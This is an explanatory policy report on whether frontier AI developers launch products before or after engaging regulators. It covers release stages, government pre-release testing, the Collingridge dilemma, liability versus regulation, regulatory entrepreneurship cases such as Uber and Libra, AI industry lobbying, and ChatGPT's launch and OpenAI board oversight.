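# Product Launches and Regulatory Engagement by Frontier AI Developers: Which Comes First

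## The possible orders of launch and government involvement

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public, and no government had reviewed it. On 26 June 2026 the company introduced its GPT-5.6 model and, at the US government's request, initially limited access to about 20 companies.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. When they finish a model, they have to choose when to release it to the public and whether to involve officials before or after release. In 2022, American developers had little choice, because the US government had no office for testing their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the creation of one to a 2023 executive order and dates its first agreements with developers to 2024. By May 2026, the office had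 agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### The stages of release

A launch, also called general availability, is the moment a model or product becomes available to the general public. Companies use the word more loosely. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview", but anyone could try it, so it was a launch in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) referred to "today's launch" before the public could use the model. General availability followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Whether officials became involved before or after "the launch" can therefore depend on which date is used, so it helps to consider the steps separately.

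A model is first used inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees already use the model for real work, such as writing code or helping to design its successor. They often use versions with fewer safeguards than customers will get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Outsiders see almost none of this, because regulators learn about internal use mostly from what the company chooses to disclose, whereas a public product generates user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also describes growing internal use under limited outside oversight. Kwon and Casper found that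 legal duties apply mainly once a system reaches the market. Some newer laws mention internal use but leave important terms undefined. When a government tests a model before launch, employees may already have been using it for some time.

In a limited preview, the developer gives access to a small, chosen group of outside customers, often called trusted partners. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A limited preview can also run through an API, as it did for the first GPT-5.6 customers. General availability removes the restriction on who may sign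 up, though the model usually stays on the developer's machines.

A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. Some developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or code. For this reason, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) instead sets out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control.

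Whether a developer can reverse a launch depends mainly on where the model's weights are. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, whether the users are employees, preview partners or the whole public. The research literature calls a deliberate version of this "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took models offline in 2026 after a government order that the company disputed, which shows that even widely used hosted models can be recalled. The recall is only partial, because it doesn't undo the discovery of software flaws that someone has already found with the model's help, and customers who have built a business on the model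 have to rebuild.

Nobody can recall published weights. Users can copy them and remove the safeguards. Solaiman considers it unreliable to restrict downloads to approved people, since recipients can pass the files on. Hosting a model also offers protection only while its weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

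A staged release is a planned series of progressively wider releases, with time between them to observe effects. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. The company could not take back a size once it was published, but it could still have stopped before releasing the next.

### Notice, consultation, testing and approval

Pre-release engagement is any dealing with government about a specific system before its launch. The term covers very different arrangements, which are best distinguished by what the government receives and what it can then do.

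When a developer gives advance notice, the government learns that a model exists, roughly what it can do, and when it will come out. Officials can use the time to prepare, for instance by warning the operators of vulnerable computer systems, but they have no part in the decision to launch.

In consultation, the developer presents a plan to the government early enough to change it and listens to the response. The government has a say in the launch but doesn't make the final decision. A US example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It concerns "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The text in the Federal Register provides for developers and the government to work together to select the trusted partners who get early access.

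In pre-release testing, the government receives the model itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. (By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).) According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the model can do, including what the public version would refuse. Evaluators from several agencies may take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement describes what follows a bad result as "voluntary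 product improvements".

Approval, also called licensing or preclearance, is a legal requirement that the government consent before launch. The developer submits evidence and waits, and officials can refuse or attach conditions to their consent. The United States regulates new medicines this way.

Testing without the power to block a launch is different in kind from approval. Under a testing agreement, the developer may launch even if the testers find something alarming or fall behind and find nothing. Under an approval regime, the product stays off the market until the agency approves it, so a slow or understaffed agency holds up launches. Testing by agreement also works only as long as developers keep agreeing to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement, and in September 2026 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports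 that it would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

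In practice, it is less clear whether developers need the government's approval. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of government to test and approve GPT-5.6. Accounts also differ on whether the government approved the customers in the model's preview or was only notified of them. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing. Outsiders can hardly settle the question because the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models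 remains hidden* reported. It is safest to say that the law provides for testing and that developers have sometimes behaved as though they needed permission.

These distinctions produce four possible orders of events. Consultation and notice share a row because in both cases the developer makes the decision and the government never handles the model.

| Order of events | What government receives before launch | What government can do before launch | Who decides on the launch |
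|---|---|---|---|
| Launch first | Nothing about the specific product | Enforce laws already in force | Developer |
| Notify, then launch | A description and a date; in consultation, a plan still open to change | Prepare, object, suggest changes | Developer |
| Test, then launch | Access to the model, often with fewer safeguards | Measure, report, ask for changes | Developer |
| Obtain approval, then launch | An application with evidence | Refuse, delay or set conditions | Government |

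A single model can fit more than one row, since its developer may have it tested in one country and launch it in another without warning anyone. Government involvement can also continue after launch, as under the CAISI agreements, which also cover assessment after release.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The question of why the order should matter is older than AI. The usual starting point is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

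Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the scale of the air pollution that followed or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but too many other things depended on the existing design. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates the argument in logical form. It holds that people can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they unfold, and that both approaches fail because predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time people react.

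An approval regime requires officials to predict a product's effects before the public has used it. Launching first can leave a product that is hard to change or withdraw. For a hosted model, this difficulty is more social than technical. The developer can switch the servers off in an afternoon, but by then customers, investors and perhaps government departments want them left on.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and advised people to stop trying to predict and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake comes to light quickly and can be undone without much difficulty. This includes keeping several options open and avoiding large sunk costs. Limited previews and staged releases fit the advice rather well, but publishing the weights of an untested model fits it badly.

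Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how often things will go wrong and how badly. In 1908, no one could have budgeted for monitoring air quality. If prediction is impossible, the advice to stay flexible gives little guidance in any particular case. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could foresee far more about it than about the car of 1908. The same is presumably true of a frontier model that follows several similar ones.

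Experience since 1980 also counts against the most pessimistic reading. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson points out that industrial democracies have managed many new risks successfully, especially where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory process emits well-known pollutants. Control has proved harder where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to pose both kinds of risk. Breaking into computers is a familiar kind of harm, and testers can check for it before release. But they cannot reproduce in a laboratory how millions of people will come to rely on a chatbot, so pre-release testing gives much less protection against effects of that sort.

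### Rules before the act and liability after it

Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules that apply before an act (*ex ante*) and liability that applies afterwards (*ex post*). An *ex ante* rule binds a company whether or not anyone is harmed. For example, it may require the company to hold a permit, pass an inspection or publish a safety plan. Under liability, the company decides for itself how to act, but a court may make it pay for harm it causes. Liability can still prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to take care.

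The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when liability or regulation works better in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because the companies can then choose the precautions and pay for failures. It works less well when a company couldn't pay for the full harm, since the company then has too little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for, or when victims might never sue. The administrative cost of each tool also matters. Shavell was writing about accidents in general, but the same considerations apply to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and Solaiman notes that harms from a released system can be difficult to trace back to it, which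 favours regulation. Using a formal model, Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that combining the two is generally better than relying on one.

Writers on AI disagree about how much to rely on action before launch and how much on remedies after harm occurs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for more attention to remedies because some harms emerge only in real use and no prior assessment can reliably anticipate them, which is Collingridge's problem of prediction. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects the arguments for acting earlier, including that some harms stay latent for a long time and that compensation does not undo an injury. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats liability as part of the solution but concedes that it cannot prevent every harm and needs to be combined with regulation.

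It also matters whom the law pursues after a launch. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that enforcement after the fact will remain the main way to police people who use AI for crimes, but it argues against using lawsuits for damages to make developers bear the costs of their products.

Rules that apply before a launch need not give officials a say over whether or when it happens. For example, a law can require every developer to publish a safety plan but leave the release date to the company. Voluntary testing is harder to classify because it happens before launch but isn't binding. But if government testers warn a developer about a specific danger and the developer launches anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit over any resulting harm.

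## How the timing of a launch shapes later rules

A launch changes who would lose from a later restriction. Once people are using a product, a restriction takes it away from them, whereas the same rule before launch would have made the developer give up its plans and denied the public something they had never had.

After a launch, users gradually build habits around the product and business customers build software that depends on it, so both have a reason to keep it. The developer's early choices, such as whether a chatbot stores past conversations or asks for proof of age, become what people expect of any similar product. Rivals copy those choices because users already understand them, so a rule that would once have affected one company now affects an industry. The developer also uses money from sales and investment to pay for lobbyists. By the time legislators propose a limit, it would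 take away something people already have, and people generally mind a loss more than a missed gain.

Two American fantasy sports sites, DraftKings and FanDuel, went through most of these steps in a few years. A draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how the sites paid out large shares of their revenue as prizes and each spent more than $100 million on television advertising. In November 2015, New York's attorney general declared that the sites were breaking the law. DraftKings replied that it had over half a million customers in the state, and both companies sued. New York legalised the contests the following year.

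Barry and Pollman also cite research finding that American policy is strongly biased towards the status quo, so changing a law is hard no matter who wants the change. This bias can help a developer that launches early, because if no law forbids the product when it comes out, its opponents have to get the law changed.

However, people may like a product without caring who regulates it. A widely used product also injures more people, and their complaints give legislators a reason to act.

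### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI* (2025), Stanford political economist Steven Callander turned this into a general argument, describing the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers and a new interest group. A government can impose the best regulation on an established technology before the industry becomes strong, but nobody yet knows what the best regulation is for a new one. Callander holds that policymakers can learn something from laboratory work, but that they can learn most of what matters, particularly the effects on society, only from real use. That use also makes the industry grow, which gives it more political power to block the regulation policymakers have learned is best.

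Callander argues that organised opposition also makes late control difficult, in addition to the reasons Collingridge gave. Economic models of learning about harm address whether a policymaker can discover a harm before it occurs, while Callander examines whether the policymaker will still have enough power to respond.

Commercial success doesn't convert directly into political power. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that organised interests predict political outcomes better than opinion polls do, because politicians respond to whoever can deliver votes. An industry's ability to deliver them depends on four things:

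- numbers, meaning the votes within the industry and its supply chain;
- message, or how much the public sympathises with it;
- money;
- coverage, meaning whether its votes are in places where the electoral system makes them count.

A rich company with few employees and a poor reputation has only one of these.

The race also affects competition between developers. The first companies in the market are the first to gain political influence, which they can use against later rivals by lobbying for standards that suit their own technology. A newcomer with a different design then risks facing rules that disadvantage it, so it has a reason to imitate the leaders. The industry can end up committed to whichever approach someone happened to try first, which economists call path dependence. Callander considers this worse than the ordinary kind, in which an early technology stays ahead because people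 have had more practice with it. Lock-in through lobbying lacks the benefit of that practice.

Engaging with regulators before release can also entrench the first movers. If a government designs its safety tests with the first few developers that volunteer their models, the tests will probably suit those developers' systems. A later company with an unusual design may then struggle to pass them.

Callander's chapter includes no statistical test of these claims. Its main real-world example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the market value of its largest companies to fund the biggest political contributions of the 2024 US elections.

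### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that use of a product starts at 1 unit in the first quarter and doubles every quarter. Suppose also that policymakers need 100 units of accumulated experience to write a good rule, and that the industry is strong enough to block any rule once use reaches 64 units a quarter.

| Quarter | Use in the quarter | Total experience | Total experience with prior testing worth 40 units |
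|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 43 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 47 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 55 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 71 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 | 103 |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 167 |

Without testing before launch, policymakers have 63 units of experience at the end of quarter six, which is too little to act on. They have 127 in quarter seven, but by then the industry can block the rule. If testing before launch has already given them 40 units, they reach 103 in quarter six, while use is still at 32, and they can act.

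Slower growth also helps, because it gives policymakers more time to learn about a product before the industry is able to block rules. When use doubles every quarter, about half of all experience comes from the latest quarter, so policymakers gain knowledge at almost the same time as the industry gains political power. If use grows by 50 per cent a quarter, policymakers reach 113 units of experience in quarter ten, when use is only about 38 units, and the industry can't block a rule until quarter twelve. Staged release can therefore help even if testers find nothing, although users wait longer for the product.

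The example favors testing because it treats experience from laboratory tests as equal to experience from real use, and because it assumes policymakers can write and pass a rule within a quarter. Few legislatures work that fast. Real political power also grows gradually instead of appearing at a threshold, so the window for action would narrow gradually.

### Callander's remedies

Callander suggests two ways to keep the race winnable. One is to separate the market from politics, so that an industry can grow without gaining control over its own rules. A legislature could hand the regulation of AI to an independent agency. Legislators could still overrule the agency, but procedural hurdles make that difficult. In the US Senate, for example, the filibuster lets a minority block most bills. The risk is regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the companies instead of the public.

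To reduce this risk, Callander proposes creating a new AI agency before the industry becomes powerful, and asks how finance might look today if the US had set up its consumer finance bureau before rather than after the abuses of the 2000s. A smaller step is to assign AI to an existing agency in advance. This prevents companies from seeking out the friendliest of several agencies with overlapping powers, and lets the legislature decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers will be in charge.

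The consumer finance bureau is an awkward model, however, because rules that shield an agency from Congress do little to protect it from a hostile president. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop nearly all their work.

Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry's structure so that market power translates less easily into political power. A general limit on size would damage innovation, so this remedy keeps the sources of influence in separate companies. For example, regulation could separate the part of the industry with the most money from the part with many jobs and a message the public likes. Whether regulation targets the underlying models or the applications built on them affects where the industry divides. In the best case, companies with opposed interests lobby against each other and thereby reveal what they know about the technology.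 Callander doesn't explain how officials could know in advance which division would have this effect.

### Launching first as a business plan

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) coined the term in its title for building a business whose plans depend significantly on changing the law. Lobbying by established companies has mostly been defensive, protecting profits from new costs or competitors. A regulatory entrepreneur, by contrast, enters a market knowing that existing law is an obstacle to the business. The change doesn't have to be formal, since a reliable promise not to enforce a law is worth as much to the company as repealing it.

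Barry and Pollman's main example is Uber. Most American cities required taxis to have a licence, and licences were scarce. In New York, the number of taxi medallions had risen only from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. According to their draft, Uber entered markets on a favourable reading of the law, or in defiance of it, and cut fares so far that it sometimes paid part of the passenger's fare itself. It hoped to be "too big to ban" by the time regulators reacted.

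Uber then mobilised its passengers. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the company's growth in New York in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for every car and directed users to a petition. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible and hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

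Barry and Pollman argue that this works only under certain conditions. The business has to grow quickly at little cost per user, communicate with its users easily, and appeal both to affluent people, whose preferences carry more political weight, and to people with more sympathetic stories. The law matters just as much:

- Fines deter a company much less than the threat of prison for its executives.
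- State and local rules are easier to change than national ones, and a company can choose where to fight. Uber surrounded Portland by starting service in neighbouring towns.
- Elected officials respond to angry users, but judges with long terms have little reason to.

The music-sharing service Napster failed on the last two counts. Record companies sued it in federal court under national copyright law. The publicity brought Napster more users, but they couldn't help it in court, and it went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court and also went bankrupt.

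Writers disagree about whether the public gains. Barry and Pollman credit Uber with breaking rules that had protected taxi owners at passengers' expense, and *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that such lawbreaking offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. But Uber also pressed for less insurance and lighter background checks than regulators wanted. The carmaker Tesla, which needed states to let it sell directly to customers, won a Washington State law that covered only manufacturers licensed there before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. The law gave Tesla the kind of first-mover advantage Callander warns about.

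Uber's victories were also less complete than the early cases suggest. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles after all. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter studied Uber in cities, state legislatures and courts and found that its politics didn't fit existing models of regulation. They use the term "disruptive regulation" for a pattern in which a newcomer first disregards the old rules and then operates under new ones of its own. Launching early gave Uber a large say in its rules but didn't exempt it from regulation.

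### Libra, which asked first

Facebook took the opposite course with Libra, a digital currency that it announced in June 2019 and planned to launch the following year. Its executives told Congress that they wouldn't offer the currency until they had dealt with regulators' concerns and obtained the necessary approvals. Lawmakers called for a halt within weeks of the announcement. By October, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had left the project. Its backers scaled it down and renamed it Diem, but it never launched, so it had no users to object when they sold its assets in January 2022. The backers said their talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project couldn't go ahead.

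The contrast between Libra and Uber is weaker evidence against asking permission than it seems, because the two companies differed in much more than timing. Facebook was already under investigation and widely distrusted, and a private currency for its billions of users could have affected central banks' control of money. Libra also did not meet several of Barry and Pollman's conditions. It faced national regulators in many countries at once, and in some US states running an unlicensed money transfer business is a felony. If Facebook had launched first, its executives might have faced prosecution, and governments could have pressed banks to cut the currency off. Whether or not it was right to stop Libra, the case does show that opponents can stop a product much more easily before anyone depends on it.

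### The AI industry's political spending

The theory only partly fits frontier AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, no licensing law prohibited it, so the company had no equivalent of the taxi rules to overturn. Since then, much of the industry's political work has aimed to prevent or shape new rules, which is closer to traditional defensive lobbying. Copyright is the main exception. Developers trained models on protected works without knowing whether courts would allow it, and in those disputes they face national law and federal judges, as Napster did.

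Lobbying on AI rose soon after the technology spread. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then climbed sharply. In 2025 it passed 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. An OpenSecrets analysis, reported by Truthout, found that the number of organisations lobbying on AI tripled in 2023 and reached 774 in 2025.

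Those totals include spending by the industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia did, according to Bloomberg Government. Lobbying responds to proposed rules as well as to growth. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a jump in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of tighter regulation.

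Frontier developers' own lobbying spending has grown quickly from a low base. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, it spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, a combined record according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta still spent far more. Its $5.9 million in the third quarter was the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Meta's influence in Washington predates its AI products, so its spending shows little about the effects of an early AI launch.

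Much more money has gone into elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they act independently of candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its main donors. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

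Estimates of the AI industry's political spending differ because they include different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated political groups at over $180 million. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* tracked more than $207 million, including money for candidates and parties. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that the networks spent $79 million on particular House and Senate races.

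This money bought less than one might expect from Callander's argument. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026, where the two networks spent more than $21 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the most that Leading the Future's affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of a South Carolina Republican. Her Democratic opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Shortly before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers attributed this to the public's growing dislike of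 the industry.

Cryptocurrency, which Callander uses as a warning, also did badly. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money. Twelve had been called by the morning after the vote, and the super PACs' side had lost nine. Most of that money was crypto's, so the tally is better evidence about crypto than about AI.

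Callander's four ingredients help explain these results. The industry had plenty of money but a poor message, and spending may have made the message worse. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the money had made AI a more visible issue for voters. The industry was also divided, with two groups of developers and investors paying to defeat each other's candidates. Callander hoped that regulation might produce such a split, but this one arose without it. Election results are only one measure of influence, though, and lobbying over a bill's wording is much harder to trace.

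### A large user base did not prevent regulation

Governments were still making rules for chatbots in 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using them. In the first half of that year, Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Minkin, for the reform group Issue One, calculated that eight of the largest technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in those six months. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. California and New York then passed safety laws for frontier developers.

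National officials have also restricted products directly. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, including the newly launched Fable 5, and the government delayed OpenAI's latest release. Both happened in the quarter when the two companies' lobbying reached a record. The Commerce Department imposed the controls under its existing powers, so there was no legislative vote for the companies to influence.

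Users may have been no obstacle partly because many AI rules take nothing away from them. Uber's passengers could see that a cap on cars would mean a longer wait that evening. But a requirement to test the next model before launch leaves the current one running, and few people will write to an official about a product they haven't tried. Policymakers should therefore find the race hardest to win when they want to remove a feature people already use, and easier when the rule covers only future releases.

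The existence of a law does not show that the industry had no influence over it. California's statute requires developers to publish safety plans but lets them choose the release date. Callander's argument is about the gap between the rules a country gets and the rules that would serve it best, and nobody has measured that gap for AI.

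## Products launched first: ChatGPT, Sora 2 and Grok

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and its video app Sora in September 2025 without seeking any government's permission. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI did the same with a feature that let its chatbot, Grok, edit people's photographs. Both companies later changed their products under outside pressure. The cases differ mainly in how long the changes took and who was affected in the meantime.

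### How OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with chatbots that used it. In mid-November 2022, its executives changed their minds and gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot based on an older model. ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reposts in full the New York Times column in which Kevin Roose reported this, based on sources inside the company. His sources said some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first and thought that feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

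Other accounts describe more hesitation. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised tools. It reversed course when those tools failed to catch on internally and Stable Diffusion was drawing attention to generative AI. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT (OODA Loop, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*). Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) write in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that some employees considered the release premature and irresponsible, and that the rival executives had in mind was reportedly Anthropic.

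According to reporting quoted by Willison (2023), ChatGPT launched so quietly that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice. Those who did bet on how many users it would have in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

The "research preview" label suited those expectations. OpenAI said it wanted feedback on ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses, and offered up to $500 in API credits through a feedback contest. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers or responded to harmful instructions. Users had fair warning, but the label had no legal effect, and European privacy law applied to the free preview as it would have to a finished product.

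Government testing of the model probably would not have changed much. The underlying GPT-3.5 series had finished training in early 2022, and customers could already use related models through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT added a free chat window that anyone could open. Most of the trouble that followed came from how many people used it and what data OpenAI collected. An evaluator measuring the model's abilities would have had little to say about these issues, but a privacy regulator with a few weeks' notice might have had much more to say.

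### What OpenAI's board knew

In 2022 OpenAI had a nonprofit board that was supposed to hold the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. No US agency could have blocked ChatGPT's launch in advance, so the board was the obvious outside check on management.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director at the time, says nobody told the board about ChatGPT before its launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. She described this as part of a pattern in which chief executive Sam Altman withheld information from directors. She repeated the account under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Local News Matters (2026) covered the same testimony but linked her remark that the board "did not know about it beforehand"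 to what it called ChatGPT-4. On the podcast, however, she was clearly talking about the original launch.

A second former director, Shivon Zilis, supports her account, having testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT without first informing the board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). Zilis wasn't a neutral witness, because she has four children with Musk, who was suing the company. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The suit was about whether the founders had betrayed a charity, so its outcome doesn't show who knew about the launch.

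OpenAI has disputed the importance of the episode more than whether it happened. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's brief removal in 2023, said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In The Economist, Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also cited a law firm's review, which found that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's removal. This is a reasonable case for treating the launch as routine in November 2022, but a weaker defence of the board's role, because a board can hardly judge whether a release is routine if it learns of the release from social media.

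Toner also testified about the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up together to review risky models before release. She said Microsoft had released one version of a model without the board's approval. She also said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the board's review, and that Altman told directors none was needed. But she said the review procedure had become "less slapdash" over time.

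### Growth and the response of rivals

By early February 2023 ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people who spoke to Roose. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported the better-known figure of 100 million monthly users in January, which the bank UBS based on traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the lower number more because Similarweb extrapolates partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million was extraordinary, given that Instagram took almost a year to reach 10 million.

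Altman seems to have seen the political risk early. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. People familiar with Altman's thinking told Roose that Altman worried hype would provoke a regulatory backlash. In late January, about two months after ChatGPT's public release, he flew to Washington to explain it to lawmakers. His caution is evidence against reading the launch as a deliberate political strategy, since a company trying to become too big to ban would presumably have advertised its growth, as Uber did.

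Google declared a "code red" and sped up its own AI products. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes Google's scramble to release its chatbot, Bard, which opened to the public in March 2023. Microsoft, already OpenAI's main backer, agreed to a $10 billion deal with the company and added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone understood how people would use or misuse them.

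The practice of launching first predates ChatGPT, though. Meta had already released BlenderBot, a chatbot that flopped. In the same month as ChatGPT, it released Galactica, a model for scientific text, and withdrew it after three days of criticism. ChatGPT's success gave competitors a reason to hurry, which Meta's releases had not, because a company that waited for officials to catch up would now have lost customers.

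### Italy's order

Italy's government was the first to interrupt ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed subscribers' payment information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* gives the Garante's reasons: OpenAI hadn't told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its models, and had no system for checking users' ages.

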